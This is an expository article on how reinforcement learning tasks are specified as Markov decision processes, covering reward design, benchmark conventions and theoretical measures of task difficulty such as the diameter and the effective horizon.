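# Task specification in reinforcement learning and the missing theory of tasks

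## What a task is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a score for what just happened. Over many attempts, it shifts toward actions that bring higher total scores. Engineers have used the method to play video games, steer stratospheric balloons and match drivers with riders, and AI companies use it to train language models. In each case, somebody first had to decide what earns a high score. That decision turns a person's idea of a job into a mathematical problem, and researchers know much more about solving such problems than about how to formulate them.

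### Environment, reward and value

A task is usually written as a Markov decision process (MDP), which combines an environment with a goal. The environment consists of the states the learner can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the states it may start from. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of researchers' test worlds, describes the environment as the fixed laws of the learner's world, which hold whatever the goal. The goal consists of a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

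"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a ball in flight does not meet this requirement because it does not show which way the ball is moving. A Markov reward similarly depends only on the latest state, action and next state.

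A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the discounted sum of that sequence is the return. Chance may enter at every step, so one policy can yield different returns on different runs. The value of a policy π is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right]$$

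Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

In a simple example, a learner starts at the bottom left of a two-by-two grid, with a flag at the top right and a fire at the bottom right. Entering either of those squares ends the run, with a reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The floor is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side of it with probability 0.1. A move off the grid leaves the learner where it was.

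Two policies both go right from the top-left square but differ at the start. The direct policy goes up and risks a slide into the fire. The cautious policy pushes left, against the edge of the grid. A slide from a leftward push can only go up or down, so the learner eventually slides up and never lands in the fire.

The value of a square is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the learner lands. We write s for the value of the start square and a for the value of the top-left square. With γ = 0.9, both policies have a = 0.8 + 0.09a + 0.09s. The direct policy has s = 0.72a + 0.09s − 0.1, and the cautious one has s = 0.81s + 0.09a. The solution for s is about 0.64 under the direct policy and about 0.44 under the cautious one, so the direct policy is better under this reward, even though about one run in eight ends in the fire. The cautious policy has a lower value because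 the learner waits ten moves on average for each upward slide. If the penalty for the fire is raised from 1 to anything above about 2.7, the cautious policy becomes the better one, even though the grid is unchanged.

### Formulating and solving

Applying reinforcement learning takes two steps. A person turns the real problem into an MDP, and then an algorithm searches for a policy with a high value in that MDP. Textbooks follow this order. For example, Bista (2026) writes the control of a drone-assisted network as an MDP before turning to algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

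Sutton and Barto work through the formulating step with an office robot that collects empty cans. They reduce its battery to two states, high and low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a penalty of 3 each time its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it. Once these are set, the best policy can be calculated. Sutton and Barto chose the penalty and the two battery levels before any learning took place, and other choices were possible. An office manager who has to fetch the robot every time might set the penalty at 30, which would give the robot more reason to recharge early, and a real battery has more than two levels.

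The choice of actions is just as open. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that someone formulating driving as a task could define the actions as pedal and steering movements, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. It calls choosing among such definitions "more art than science".

These choices matter even in a benchmark that researchers have used for more than a decade. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows that the MDP learners face in practice differs from the obvious one, in which the state is the screen, the action is the joystick position and the game emulator determines what happens next. A single frame does not determine what comes next, so the usual software stacks four frames together. It also repeats each action for four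 frames and cuts the 18 joystick events down to the ones that do something in a given game, which leaves 8 in Phoenix. Since an influential 2015 paper, researchers have also commonly clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so the learner cannot distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000. When Castro varied the frame and action settings for one well-known algorithm, its scores changed a great deal. Two groups that report results on the same game may therefore have solved different MDPs.

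Researchers also formulate tasks for language models as MDPs. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) does this for answering a question by searching the web. Each action is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The starting state is the system prompt plus the user's question, and a run can last only up to a fixed number of turns.

A proof that an algorithm finds the optimal policy covers only the step of solving the MDP. It holds even if the MDP describes the intended task badly.

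### Alice and Bob

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the formulating step using two characters. Alice is the designer and has a task in mind. Bob is the learner, a program that maximizes whatever reward it receives. Alice can't give Bob her wishes directly, so she constructs a signal from which he can learn. She has to decide what the task is and, separately, what signal conveys it. Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer to the second question. The first question comes before it, and Alice may understand the task in terms that Bob cannot represent at all.

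The distinction matters when one tries to write a task down. Their example is a well-known gridworld from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, four squares wide and three high, with an interior wall square, a flag, a fire and a start in the bottom-left corner. The natural way to state the task is "reach the flag as quickly as possible". This identifies the best behavior but doesn't rank the others. Most people would say that walking straight into the fire is worse than sitting in the start corner forever, but the instruction doesn't imply this.

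Suppose that moves never slip, γ is 0.9, and the flag is five moves from the start and the fire is four. The reward functions below differ, but each makes a shortest route to the flag optimal.

| Reward function | Return: shortest route to the flag | Return: straight into the fire | Return: staying in the corner forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the flag | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 at the flag, −1 at the fire | 0.66 | −0.73 | 0 |
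| +10 at the flag, −1 for every move | 2.47 | −3.44 | −10 |

If the only reward is at the flag, burning and idling earn the same return. Adding a penalty at the fire makes burning worse than idling. Adding a penalty for every step instead, which is a common way to encourage speed, makes burning better than idling, because the fire stops the penalties. The difference would not show in a learner that always reaches the flag by a shortest route, but it would show in one that is half-trained or finds the way to the flag blocked.

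Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice specify more than the best policy. She may name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies, or rank individual runs (trajectories). Abel and Herrmann's lecture slides (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) give everyday examples. "Get there in under ten steps on average" sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, while "Within five steps, failing that within ten, otherwise don't bother" ranks them. The rankings can be partial, so Alice may leave some pairs uncompared.

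On this account, a task is a preference over ways of behaving in an environment. A task specification is the formal object that conveys the task to a learner. It may be a reward function with a discount factor, a logical formula, or a program that grades the learner's attempts.

The two can differ even in the gridworld. In one experiment, Abel and colleagues made the floor slippery, so that the learner slipped on 35% of moves, and had Alice accept just two policies. Both were extremely cautious near the fire and relied on slips to get past it, like the cautious policy in the four-square example. A learner trained on the ordinary reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire came close to these policies but never quite matched them, because that reward favored slightly different behavior.

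Researchers disagree about what belongs to the task specification, and the discount factor is the clearest case. Abel and colleagues count it as part of the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* lists it under the task. Castro leaves it out of the MDP and suggests that optimality is relative to the agent, because the best policy depends on the agent's discount. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use reward and discount together to represent the designer's preferences. Their grouping makes the most sense when the question is what the designer has asked for, since changing either one can change which policy is best.

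Alice also needs a way to judge the result, and it need not be the reward. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, divides the reward design problem into four parts: an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a separate fitness function that scores the learned policy. The fitness function is a task metric, the measure the designer uses to judge success. Atari research also has a task metric. Castro notes that researchers train with a discount but report undiscounted scores, which is a different objective from the one most of their agents are trained to maximize.

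All this assumes that Alice knows what she wants. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption slightly with what they call specification uncertainty. Their designer is initially unsure which reward function represents her preferences, though she could write them down given enough time. This still assumes that her preferences already exist. A designer who forms her preferences while watching Bob learn would need a different model.

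### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly treated reward as the signal that conveys a task. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward. Abel and Herrmann trace the wording to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. For the hypothesis to be true, one number per step must be enough to express any goal, and success must depend on the sum of those numbers over time, averaged over possible runs.

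In Alice's terms, the hypothesis says that for any task and any environment, there is a reward function that conveys that task in that environment. Stated this way, the hypothesis is a mathematical claim, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the exact conditions under which it holds.

### What a theory of tasks would be about

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) argued that AI had no general theory of tasks. An aeronautical engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means for the airplane, but an AI researcher who swaps one test for another usually cannot say how the two are related. The paper called for a theory that would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, estimate the time and energy they require, and construct new ones to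 order. All of these uses take the task as given. When Alice has to specify the task, the theory also has to cover how she gets from what she wants to what she writes down.

A theory of tasks would have to start by defining what a specification means, which is the preference over policies it expresses in a given environment. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics and treat reward as the form of a goal and a preference over behavior as its content. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language.

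Two specifications are equivalent when they express the same preference, whether in one environment or in all of them. Doubling every reward in the table above doubles every return without changing any ranking, so it gives an equivalent specification. The three rows of the table have the same best policy but rank the failures differently, so whether they count as equivalent depends on how much of the ranking matters to Alice.

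Difficulty is the amount of experience and computation that any learner would need to find a good policy. It is a property of the environment and the specification together, so the speed of a particular algorithm is at best indirect evidence of it. Two specifications can share an optimal policy and still differ in difficulty, for instance when one gives reward only at the goal and the other also gives reward for progress toward it.

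The remaining question is whether the specification is adequate, meaning that the preference it expresses is close enough to Alice's that a Bob who pursues it well gives her what she wanted. The MDP alone cannot settle this, because it contains the specified preference but not Alice's own. In the four-square grid, the equations give 0.64 for the direct policy and 0.44 for the cautious one, but Alice has to decide whether a one-in-eight chance of ending in the fire is acceptable.

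## Why research has concentrated on algorithms

A workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2021 examined how the design of a task affects what a learner learns. Its announcement, *Ecological Theory of RL* (2021), describes a mismatch between research and practice. Researchers like to design algorithms that work in any MDP because such algorithms apply to the widest range of problems. But people who use these algorithms on a real problem spend much of their time choosing states and actions, adjusting the reward function and deciding how to collect data.

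The organizers saw the same split in supervised learning, where researchers usually keep the dataset fixed and try different models, while practitioners often keep the model and improve the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the environment and the reward correspond to the dataset, since they determine what the learner experiences. The organizers borrowed the word "ecological" from Gibson's work in psychology. They wanted researchers to study algorithms together with their environments, and they called for a systematic approach to task design.

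They asked how to gauge the complexity of a problem, which classes of algorithms can handle which classes of problems, and how to write practical guidelines for formulating tasks that a learner can solve. All three questions are about whether a learner can solve a task, not whether the task is the one somebody wanted. The day's programme at NeurIPS included Joelle Pineau on what makes a problem interesting, Benjamin Van Roy on "environment capacity", and the launch of BIG-Gym, a challenge that invited the public to contribute environments.

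The organizers listed existing theory on curricula, on when two MDPs are equivalent, on how much experience learning requires and on the statistics of benchmarks. They complained that it had little connection with the work of people who build environments.

### The appeal of generality

An MDP is a flexible template. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives setting a motor's voltage and deciding whether to go to graduate school as examples of actions. A theorem about MDPs therefore covers a wide range of problems. One basic theorem is that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Dynamic programming can find such a policy by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

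Task design offers few results that apply beyond a single task. Suppose an engineer discovers that a can-collecting robot needs a rescue penalty of 30 in one office. That number may be wrong for the office next door. But a proof that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy holds in both offices, and also in a different setting such as a chemical plant. Researchers who want results that others can use therefore have good reason to work on algorithms.

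Professional rewards follow the same pattern. *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, compares citation counts for methods and benchmarks. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations. The report on the translation contest that served as its main benchmark had about 1,300. Yao argues that new methods were cited more because they were harder to create, more exciting and more widely useful, while defining a task often meant turning something people already do, such as translation or chess, into a test. The citation counts mostly reflect the wider usefulness of methods, since a biologist can use a Transformer without any interest in translation.

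### Benchmarks that keep the task fixed

To show that one algorithm is better than another, a researcher has to run both on the same task. If the reward or the physics differs between the runs, the higher score may come from that difference. Researchers have therefore built software that keeps the task fixed.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used example. A learner sends Gym an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a flag indicating whether the episode, or run, is over. The reward comes with the environment, so a researcher who uses Gym never has to write one. Brockman and colleagues even call their tasks "environments". They also promised to change an environment's version number whenever its behavior changed, for example from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, because results from before and after a change cannot be compared.

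*Gymnasium* (2024), Gym's successor, keeps this arrangement. It describes the environment as its central abstraction and identifies each environment by name and version number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar practices for testing language-model agents, including logging random seeds and recording the environment's version next to each leaderboard score.

These are sensible rules for measuring algorithms, but they discourage the study of tasks. As *From Pixels to Digital Agents* points out, one environment can support any number of tasks if the reward varies. A benchmark normally supplies one reward, and a researcher who changes it can no longer compare their results with anyone else's.

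Version numbers don't guarantee that everyone faces the same task, either. Castro, one of the workshop's organizers, argues that researchers define algorithms for MDPs but test them on software, and rarely say how the two correspond. Besides the settings for frames, actions and rewards, Castro describes what happens when a player loses a life. In Atari games with several lives, the software can end an episode when the player first loses a life or when the game is over, and the choice can change a learner's score considerably. By default, the common software libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium wait until the game is over, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end the episode when a life is lost.

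Castro also compared two well-known algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking depended on the subset. Researchers train for anywhere from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and earlier work that Castro cites found that the length of training can also change the ranking. Castro recommends that papers state exactly which MDP they used, report the discounts for training and scoring, and tune algorithms on different games from those used to compare them.

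Castro still defends the Atari games as a benchmark because professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so reinforcement learning researchers had no chance to build them around their own methods. Robotics benchmarks often lack this protection. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) examines a popular set of simulated robots whose designers had already chosen helpful observations, actions, rewards, starting positions and rules for ending an episode early. Park and colleagues call this work environment shaping. They removed one choice at a time, retrained a learner and scored the result in a version of the environment without any shaping.

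A humanoid robot scored 7,554 with all the shaping in place. Its score fell to 5,237 when it received only a sparse reward, to 705 when episodes no longer ended early, to 67 when its actions were raw motor torques, and to 0 when it observed the simulator's entire raw state. The reward mattered least of these four, although it receives most of the attention in research on automated design. The pattern was different for a robot hand, which scored 0 with a sparse reward but more than tripled its original score when it trained on a single goal instead of a range. Park and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind hide the true problem. An algorithm that does well on them gets credit for work that people did before training started.

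### Starting from a finished MDP

Theory usually begins after someone has formulated the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* offers some advice on representing states and actions, but says its main concern is how to learn once someone has chosen them. In the driving example, it leaves as an exercise whether there is any basis for preferring one set of actions to another. Yao complains that the textbook contains almost nothing about environments. That is a little unfair, since the chapter formulates a chemical reactor and a robot arm as MDPs, but it presents the finished formulations without a method for producing them.

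Researchers have good reason to start with a fixed MDP. "Optimal" has an exact meaning only once the MDP is fixed, and theorists need that meaning to ask how close an algorithm gets to optimal and how quickly.

The convention causes trouble when the formulation is in doubt. *Clarifying RL*, from the blog Interconnects, gives the example of a program that chooses what people see on social media. The obvious formulation treats the program as the learner and its users as the environment. But users change, partly because of what the program shows them, while reinforcement learning normally assumes an environment whose rules stay the same. One could also treat the user as the learner and the program as the environment. Interconnects concludes that every formulation is a slightly incorrect model of reality, although learners generally treat the reward as the truth.

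### Calls for a theory of tasks

Thórisson and colleagues called for a task theory in 2016, five years before the workshop, and their call was broader. Work on evaluation had produced some measures of complexity and difficulty, but they thought it had gone no further. They wanted a theory grounded in physics, in which every task has limits on time and energy, because every real activity does.

Their example is a simplified game of air hockey. A puck starts at position 2 on a frictionless surface and has to pass position 10 before time 5, with some of an initial 10 units of energy left. The learner observes the puck's position and controls the force on it, up to a limit of 10. Thórisson and colleagues say the fastest solution is to push as hard as possible. But if energy is force times distance, full force over all 8 units would use 80 units of energy. At full force, the learner could push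 for only slightly less than one unit of distance and would then have to let the puck coast. A designer can work this out from the description before any learner tries the task, and can then add friction, wind or a second dimension and calculate the effect. Thórisson and colleagues envied aeronautics for this kind of analysis.

They admitted that their proposal was only a beginning, and that even buying bread would need a very large model. Their definition of a task also included how someone communicates it to the learner, whether through a description, hints or rewards alone. The air-hockey example omits this communication.

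Robots work in factories, and some vacuum floors at home, but each does a narrow job, and nobody is close to building a robot butler. In *The Task Specification Problem*, a paper for the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, Agrawal (2022) reviews the main ideas for making robots more general and concludes that the primary challenge is how people transfer their knowledge to robots. Agrawal considers better learning algorithms and hardware secondary. This is a judgment about the direction of the field, and the paper does not offer a solution. A later workshop on the question, *Robotic Tasks and How to Specify Them?*, covered, among other topics, how a robot could express uncertainty about its task.

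The later paper by Park and colleagues, which comes from Agrawal's laboratory, gives the argument some practical support. Many recent successes in training robots in simulation used one general-purpose algorithm, PPO, often with its default settings, while people worked on shaping the environment for each new task. Research on general algorithms has therefore succeeded well enough that environment shaping is now the bottleneck. Yet Park and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined the task. They want to automate the steps between that definition and a trained robot, and they leave the definition itself to Agrawal's earlier paper.

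### Too much attention to environments?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They think the field has concentrated on environments and neglected agents, meaning the learners themselves. The standard mathematical model of an environment is the MDP or one of its variants, but they find no clear equivalent for agents. An algorithm such as Q-learning describes only one way an agent might work, not what agents have in common. Without a standard model of an agent, researchers struggle to say where an agent ends and its environment begins.

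The second "dogma" Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan describe is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. The MDP encourages this view because it always has an optimal policy to find. They would rather study agents that keep adapting. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis, which they want researchers to use with more awareness of its limits.

Gym's design helps explain how both complaints can be right. Brockman and colleagues defined a standard interface for environments so that people could compare algorithms. They deliberately left the learner undefined, a choice they present under the heading "Environments, not agents", to let users work with any algorithm they liked.

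A standard form for environments does not specify which environments matter or what people want done in them. The three reward functions in the earlier gridworld ranked burning and idling differently, but all are equally valid parts of an MDP, so the definition of an MDP gives Alice no reason to choose one over another. The field can therefore have a standard model of environments, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan say, and still lack the account of task design that the workshop sought. It can also have hundreds of algorithms without having a general model of an agent.

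Several researchers accept both complaints. Thórisson and colleagues kept the learner's mind out of their task theory to avoid confusing the two, but added that AI needed theories of learning and of agents. Castro suggests that techniques transfer poorly to new problems partly because researchers have focused on environments at the expense of agents, and in the same paper asks them to specify their environments more precisely.

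For Thórisson and colleagues, a learner completes a task when it reaches the goal states and avoids the failure states. That definition hardly applies to an agent that is meant to keep improving forever. The two kinds of theory also depend on each other. As the driving example shows, a designer cannot list the available actions without deciding what belongs to the agent, so a theory of tasks needs at least a minimal model of an agent.

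### Task design since 2025

Yao offers a third diagnosis, based on the history of OpenAI. The company began by building environments, first Gym and then two projects, World of Bits and Universe, meant to turn the internet and the computer into games a learner could play. This work led to successes in the video game Dota and with robotic hands, but the learners did not master ordinary computer use, and skills from one domain did not carry over to another. Yao says the missing ingredient was prior knowledge, which language models acquire by training on huge amounts of text. Once a model has that knowledge and can reason before it acts, the reinforcement learning algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

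This is one researcher's retrospective account, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that better environments alone may not solve the problem. Prior knowledge also changes what a designer has to write down, because a model trained on a lot of text about kitchens needs less explanation of what "clean up" means than a learner that starts from nothing.

Yao nevertheless expects attention to shift from solving problems to defining them. Yao criticizes benchmarks for usually having an agent work alone from start to finish, while a real customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Benchmarks also usually score each task separately, while a software engineer gets better at working on a company's code with each problem solved. Yao compares the skills needed to define problems to those of a product manager, which suggests a craft more than a theory.

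Engineers have begun to treat environments as products. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a public registry where people can share and revise environments independently of the code that trains a model. One stated purpose is to make it easier to run controlled comparisons between variants of an environment, which fixed benchmarks discourage. In a 2026 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown, who leads applied research at the company, said that to make progress, developers have to choose an algorithm and also build tasks, worlds and scoring methods that remain useful in situations they did not foresee. A registry makes variants easier to test, but it does not explain why one is better than another.

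*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) comes closest to making a case against a theory of tasks. Silver and Sutton agree that specification was an obstacle. They write that reinforcement learning succeeded in simulations with precisely defined rewards but did not move on to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They propose letting the reward develop during learning, so that nobody has to write a complete specification in advance. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, a neural network would turn signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction would adjust how it combines them.

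If this works, it removes much of the work of writing rewards by hand, but people still have to specify the task. Silver and Sutton describe their scheme as optimizing on two levels, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it. Someone has to decide what feedback to collect, when to collect it and how much it counts. A user who reports satisfaction every evening and one who reports it after a yearly medical check would give the system different objectives, even if both had asked for the same thing.

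## How the environment makes a task easy or hard to learn

One part of a theory of tasks already exists. Theorists have developed many measures of how hard an MDP is to solve, a question that also came up at the 2021 workshop. Most of them measure either sample complexity or regret. Sample complexity is the number of steps a learner needs before it is likely to have found a good policy. Regret is how much less reward the learner collects while learning than an optimal policy would have collected. A learner that explores aggressively for a short time can have low sample complexity and high regret.

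Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, divide difficulty into two parts. Visitation complexity is the difficulty of reaching all the states, and estimation complexity is the difficulty of working out the best policy from what the learner has seen. A long maze is hard mainly because of visitation. Choosing between two slot machines with almost the same payout is hard because of estimation. The learner can try either at any time but needs many pulls to tell which is better.

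### Diameter

The diameter of an environment measures visitation complexity. For every pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the average length of the slowest of these trips:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[T^{\pi}_{s \to s'}\right]$$

Here T is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from s to s′. A long corridor has a larger diameter than an open room with the same number of squares.

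Theorists use the diameter, D, in guarantees about learning. An older result shows that in an MDP with S states and A actions, the regret of an algorithm called UCRL2 after T steps is at most about DS√(AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound of about √(DΓSAT) for a refined version of the algorithm, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Doubling the diameter doubles the first bound but raises the second by only about 41%. Both bounds apply to the same environments, so part of the first bound's dependence on the diameter came from the algorithm and its analysis.

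A related measure, the mixing time, is the number of steps after which a learner's location hardly depends on where it started. Conserva and Rauber consider it a poor measure of difficulty because it is defined by the slowest-mixing policy, although a learner can choose where to go. The diameter allows for that choice but does not depend on the reward. Theorists often measure estimation complexity by the gap in value between the best action in a state and another action. Small gaps are hard to detect, but choosing the worse action then loses little value, so a nearly optimal policy may be easy to find even when the exact optimum is not.

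### The effective horizon

In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and a learner may have to try almost every possible sequence to find it. With A actions and T steps, there are A^T sequences. By this estimate, a learner could need about 10²⁵ steps of experience for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, but the algorithms PPO and DQN each need fewer than 1.5 million.

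Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain this difference with a surprising property. In about two-thirds of the MDPs they studied, a learner can act optimally by always picking the action that would turn out best if it acted at random afterwards.

They built a simple algorithm around this property, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each point in a run, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each try with random actions, and repeats this m times. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next point. The effective horizon H combines the two numbers:

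$$H = \min_{k} \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where m_k is the smallest number of repeats that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With the best choice of k, GORP uses T²A^H steps of experience, so H takes the place of the full horizon T in the exponent.

For example, suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after ten correct presses in a row. One wrong press ruins the attempt, but the learner still has to finish its ten presses. The only reward is 1 for opening the lock. After a correct first press, random pressing opens the lock with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. After a wrong first press, nothing opens it. The correct button therefore has a higher average return, but a learner rarely sees evidence of this. If GORP looks one press ahead and breaks ties at random, it needs to try each button 237 times at each of the ten positions to have an even chance of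 getting the whole sequence right, which takes about 47,000 presses. That gives 1 + log₂ 237, or about 8.9. Looking further ahead lowers this figure only slightly, so the effective horizon is almost as long as the full horizon of ten.

Now suppose the learner earns 1 for each correct press until its first mistake. The best policy is the same, but one try of each button is enough to identify the correct one, since it always earns at least 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The effective horizon drops to 1, and GORP needs 200 presses. Giving the whole sum at the end of the run doesn't change this, because GORP uses only the total from each try. Both locks have the same diameter because their states and transitions are identical.

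### Predicting real algorithms

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state, transition and reward in 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen, a collection of generated video games, and 33 from simple gridworlds. They then ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 MDPs and DQN in 117. PPO succeeded in 80 of the 104 MDPs where acting greedily on the results of random play was optimal, and in 15 of the other 51.

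They also compared the amount of experience each measure predicts with the amount the algorithms needed when they succeeded. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure put the MDPs in the right order of difficulty.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Time for random actions to cover every state and action | 0.35 | 0.27 |
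| Number of steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Experience the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon predicts PPO's results about as well as DQN's results do, and it predicts DQN's results about as well as PPO's do. Its predictions of the actual number of steps each algorithm needs are rougher, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

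The original definition covers only deterministic environments. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended it to stochastic ones, using MDPs altered so that every step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these MDPs, acting greedily on the results of random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. They also built a version of GORP that uses a neural network to generalize between states. Where both PPO and DQN found an optimal policy, this algorithm also found one 85% of the time, and it never succeeded where both failed.

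This is good evidence about why some games are easier than others, but it is hard to use for planning. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the MDP, which a designer with a new robot doesn't have. Some of the tables Laidlaw and colleagues used had tens of millions of states, even after they cut the runs to at most 200 steps.

### A limit for every learner

GORP is one algorithm, so its needs do not show what a cleverer learner could do. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, looked for a limit that applies to all learners. Their measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, describes a class 𝓜 of MDPs that the learner might be facing. It cannot sensibly describe a single known MDP, since a learner that knows the MDP can simply calculate the best policy. In the notation used here for value, the coefficient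 is:

$$\min_{p} \; \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[V_M^{*} - V_M^{\pi} - \lambda \, d^2\!\left(M(\pi), \bar{M}(\pi)\right)\right]$$

The formula describes a game between the learner and an opponent. The learner has a current guess about the MDP, M̄, and chooses a mixture p of policies to try. The opponent then chooses the true MDP, M, to make the result as bad as possible for the learner. The difference between the first two terms is the value the learner loses by following π instead of the best policy for M. The last term offsets this loss by the information the learner gains, where d is the distance between what the learner would observe under M and what it would expect under M̄, and λ sets the weight of that information. The coefficient is large when the learner could be losing a lot of reward while seeing nothing that contradicts its guess.

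For a choice among A slot machines, the coefficient is proportional to A/λ, so difficulty increases with the number of machines. Foster and colleagues prove that the coefficient sets a lower limit on any learner's regret. They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit when the learner can estimate the MDP well from data. For MDPs in which the values of actions under the best policy are a linear function of d known features, they show that the difficulty of learning can grow as 2^d in general but only as d if the environment is deterministic. With 20 features, 2^d is about a million.

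The theory is still incomplete. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) addresses the gap between the upper and lower bounds but leaves open how hard the MDP is to estimate. The coefficient is also impractical to calculate for the environments most researchers use. A textbook treatment, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), concludes that researchers have to study difficulty and algorithms together, because the coefficient both limits what any learner can achieve and determines how much a good one should explore.

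### Measuring difficulty without a table

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, proposed a measure that needs only a simulator. They fill a neural network with random weights θ, let it act for many runs without any training, and record the returns R. After repeating this with thousands of networks, they calculate:

$$I(R;\Theta) = \mathcal{H}(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathcal{H}(R \mid \theta)\right]$$

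𝓗 stands for entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term is the unpredictability of returns across the networks, and the second is the unpredictability that remains once the network is known. The capacity is zero if every network scores zero, because both terms are zero, or if returns vary only through luck, because the terms are equal. It is high when the choice of network largely determines the return, which should make it easier for a learner to tell good policies from bad ones. A variant, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable that is more likely to be "yes" the closer a run comes to the best return.

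In a five-state example, the capacity fell from 0.087 to 0.064 to 0.050 as Furuta and colleagues moved the reward from one step away to two and then three. They also compared both measures with the average scores of many learning algorithms on 12 standard control problems. The variant had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores, compared with 0.37 for a simpler measure, the variance of the random networks' returns. With only 12 problems, the variant's true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.9. The calculation also took a lot of computation, with 56 million untrained runs per problem.

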